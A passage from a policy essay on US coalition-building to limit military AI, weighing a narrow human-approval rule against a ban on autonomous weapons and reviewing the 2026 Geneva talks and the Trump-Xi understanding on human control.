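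Coalitions for restraint will still need Republicans in Congress. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, which would require many Republicans. The defense bill is the best vehicle because it authorizes the armed forces' programs, which makes it hard for a president to veto. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, recommends this route.

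The new majority will also face public pressure to end the Iran war, which could crowd out military AI again.

### Campaign groups, employees and veterans

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, campaigns for a treaty that would keep humans in control of the use of force. It already recruits among the generations most opposed to military AI, through a youth network and a program for technology workers. Lex International, a legal advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute also press governments for a treaty.

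In Washington, the Arms Control Association analyzes the bills, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict criticizes their loopholes. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the center, prefers Gillibrand's approach, a vote in Congress, to letting the government grant itself waivers. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued that the bills still left important gaps in protecting civilians. Demand Progress, a progressive group, concentrates on surveillance and the Pentagon's access to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation is better placed to reach across parties. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who held senior Pentagon posts, and he signed the bipartisan letter defending Anthropic.

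Employees have had one clear success, and it did not last. In 2018 several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google let its contract expire. By June 2026 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can easily turn to competitors that agree.

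Veterans' support might reassure Republicans more than any other group's. Kelly, Reed and Barrett all served in the military, and nearly all voters who have served want a human to make the final decision. The campaign has no equivalent of the retired commanders who endorsed a landmine ban in 1996, though serving officers have come close to providing one. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI, and that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

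### A narrow rule or a ban

People who favor a narrow rule argue that any law passed before 2029 needs Republican votes, and that requiring a human to make the final decision is the only demand about weapons that most Republicans already accept. A law with support in both parties is also more likely to outlast the next change of president. Republican leaders also have less reason to turn their supporters against a rule that looks less like a Democratic cause.

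Those who want a ban reply that a narrow rule could leave the worst dangers untouched. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames old information in Maven, by then a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Requiring an officer to approve a strike gives little protection if the officer sees the same outdated record. On this view, the demand that unites voters is too narrow because it covers only machines acting alone, and strikes approved by people are already killing civilians.

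Advocates of a ban can also point to the commitment of their supporters, which helped the landmine campaigners. Many women, young people and Democrats object strongly to military AI. Opening with a demand for a ban also leaves advocates room to compromise, which they would not have if they opened with "appropriate human judgment." The roughly 50% of likely voters who oppose AI target selection are also a sizable base of support.

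Supporters of a ban are concentrated in one party, so the ban strategy depends on that party controlling the government. The narrow strategy's main weakness is vagueness. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined could make the law meaningless.

Campaigners can pursue both a narrow rule and broader limits if they start with the narrow rule. Requiring a named person to approve each intentionally lethal strike is more precise than anything the Senate committee wrote, and it keeps Republicans in the coalition. The committee's requirements to record how systems select targets and to log their failures matter at least as much, because they would show how often approved strikes go wrong. That evidence could persuade people who judge weapons by their results to support broader limits, including some of the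 Republicans who now accept AI target selection. But if the Pentagon keeps the records secret, or Congress drops the requirements from the final bill, campaigners would probably get no further than the narrow rule.

### The case against restraint

Some people oppose any special limit on military AI because they think rivals will not accept the same one. Hegseth has said the Pentagon will choose AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

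Autonomous weapons can react faster than weapons that need a person's approval, and they can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link to an operator. An army that gives up both advantages would lose soldiers, and perhaps battles, to one that does not. A treaty requiring human approval would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. The difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which an army can change in minutes. A government answerable to its courts and press would therefore keep to the treaty, while a dictatorship could sign it and cheat. Public opinion gives this argument some support, since a majority of Americans would support autonomous weapons if other countries built them first.

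The argument is strong against a permanent ban that only the United States observes. It is much weaker against a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because handing over that decision would give a country little advantage and could start a war by mistake. It is also weak against requirements to test weapons and record their failures, since a weapon that hits the wrong target does not help the army that fires it. Its strength against requiring a human to make the final decision depends on how much time there is. The requirement is a small handicap when commanders have minutes or hours to choose a target, but a large one when a ship has seconds to stop a missile, which is why Gillibrand's bill exempts missile defense. Jammed drones are the hardest case, because an exception for them could leave the rule with little effect on battlefields where jamming is constant.

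### Geneva and Shenzhen

International talks are the obvious answer to the worry about rivals, but those held in Geneva in November 2026 produced little. Countries met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. This UN-backed treaty covers weapons that cause excessive suffering. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

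The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Accounts differ on who was responsible. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so either country alone could have stopped a stronger text.

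Most of the countries in Geneva supported work toward a treaty, and they could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable. It would not resolve the objection about rivals, because the countries building the weapons are the most likely to stay out.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), by Voice of America, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

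The understanding is unwritten, so it binds nobody, and an officer who merely switches a system on could count as "involved." It may still help campaigners in Washington, because Republicans now have a statement from their own president's cabinet that humans belong in these decisions. Congress could write that principle into law without waiting for China.
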